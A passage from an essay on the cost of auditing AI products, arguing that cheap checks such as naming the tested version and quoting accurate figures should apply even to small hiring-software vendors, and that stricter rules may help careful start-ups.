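Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits will always cost something, and that careful developers are at a competitive disadvantage if only they pay. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Exempting those companies is sensible for catastrophic risks if only the largest models pose them, but it would be a poor rule for hiring software, because an applicant who loses a job over a meaningless score is harmed just as much when the seller is a start-up.

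The objection is much stronger against compulsory audits than against the cheaper checks. A company can name the version it tested and write down a criterion in an afternoon, and Workado could have quoted the students' lower accuracy figure at no cost. A company can also claim less: if it can't afford to show that its software measures conscientiousness, it can sell a tool that transcribes interviews and let the employer judge character.

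Small companies with good evidence may even gain from stricter rules. Brundage and colleagues point out that, without independent checks, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost. A start-up that spends a fifth of its revenue on a proper study gains little if buyers can't tell that study from a competitor's brochure.
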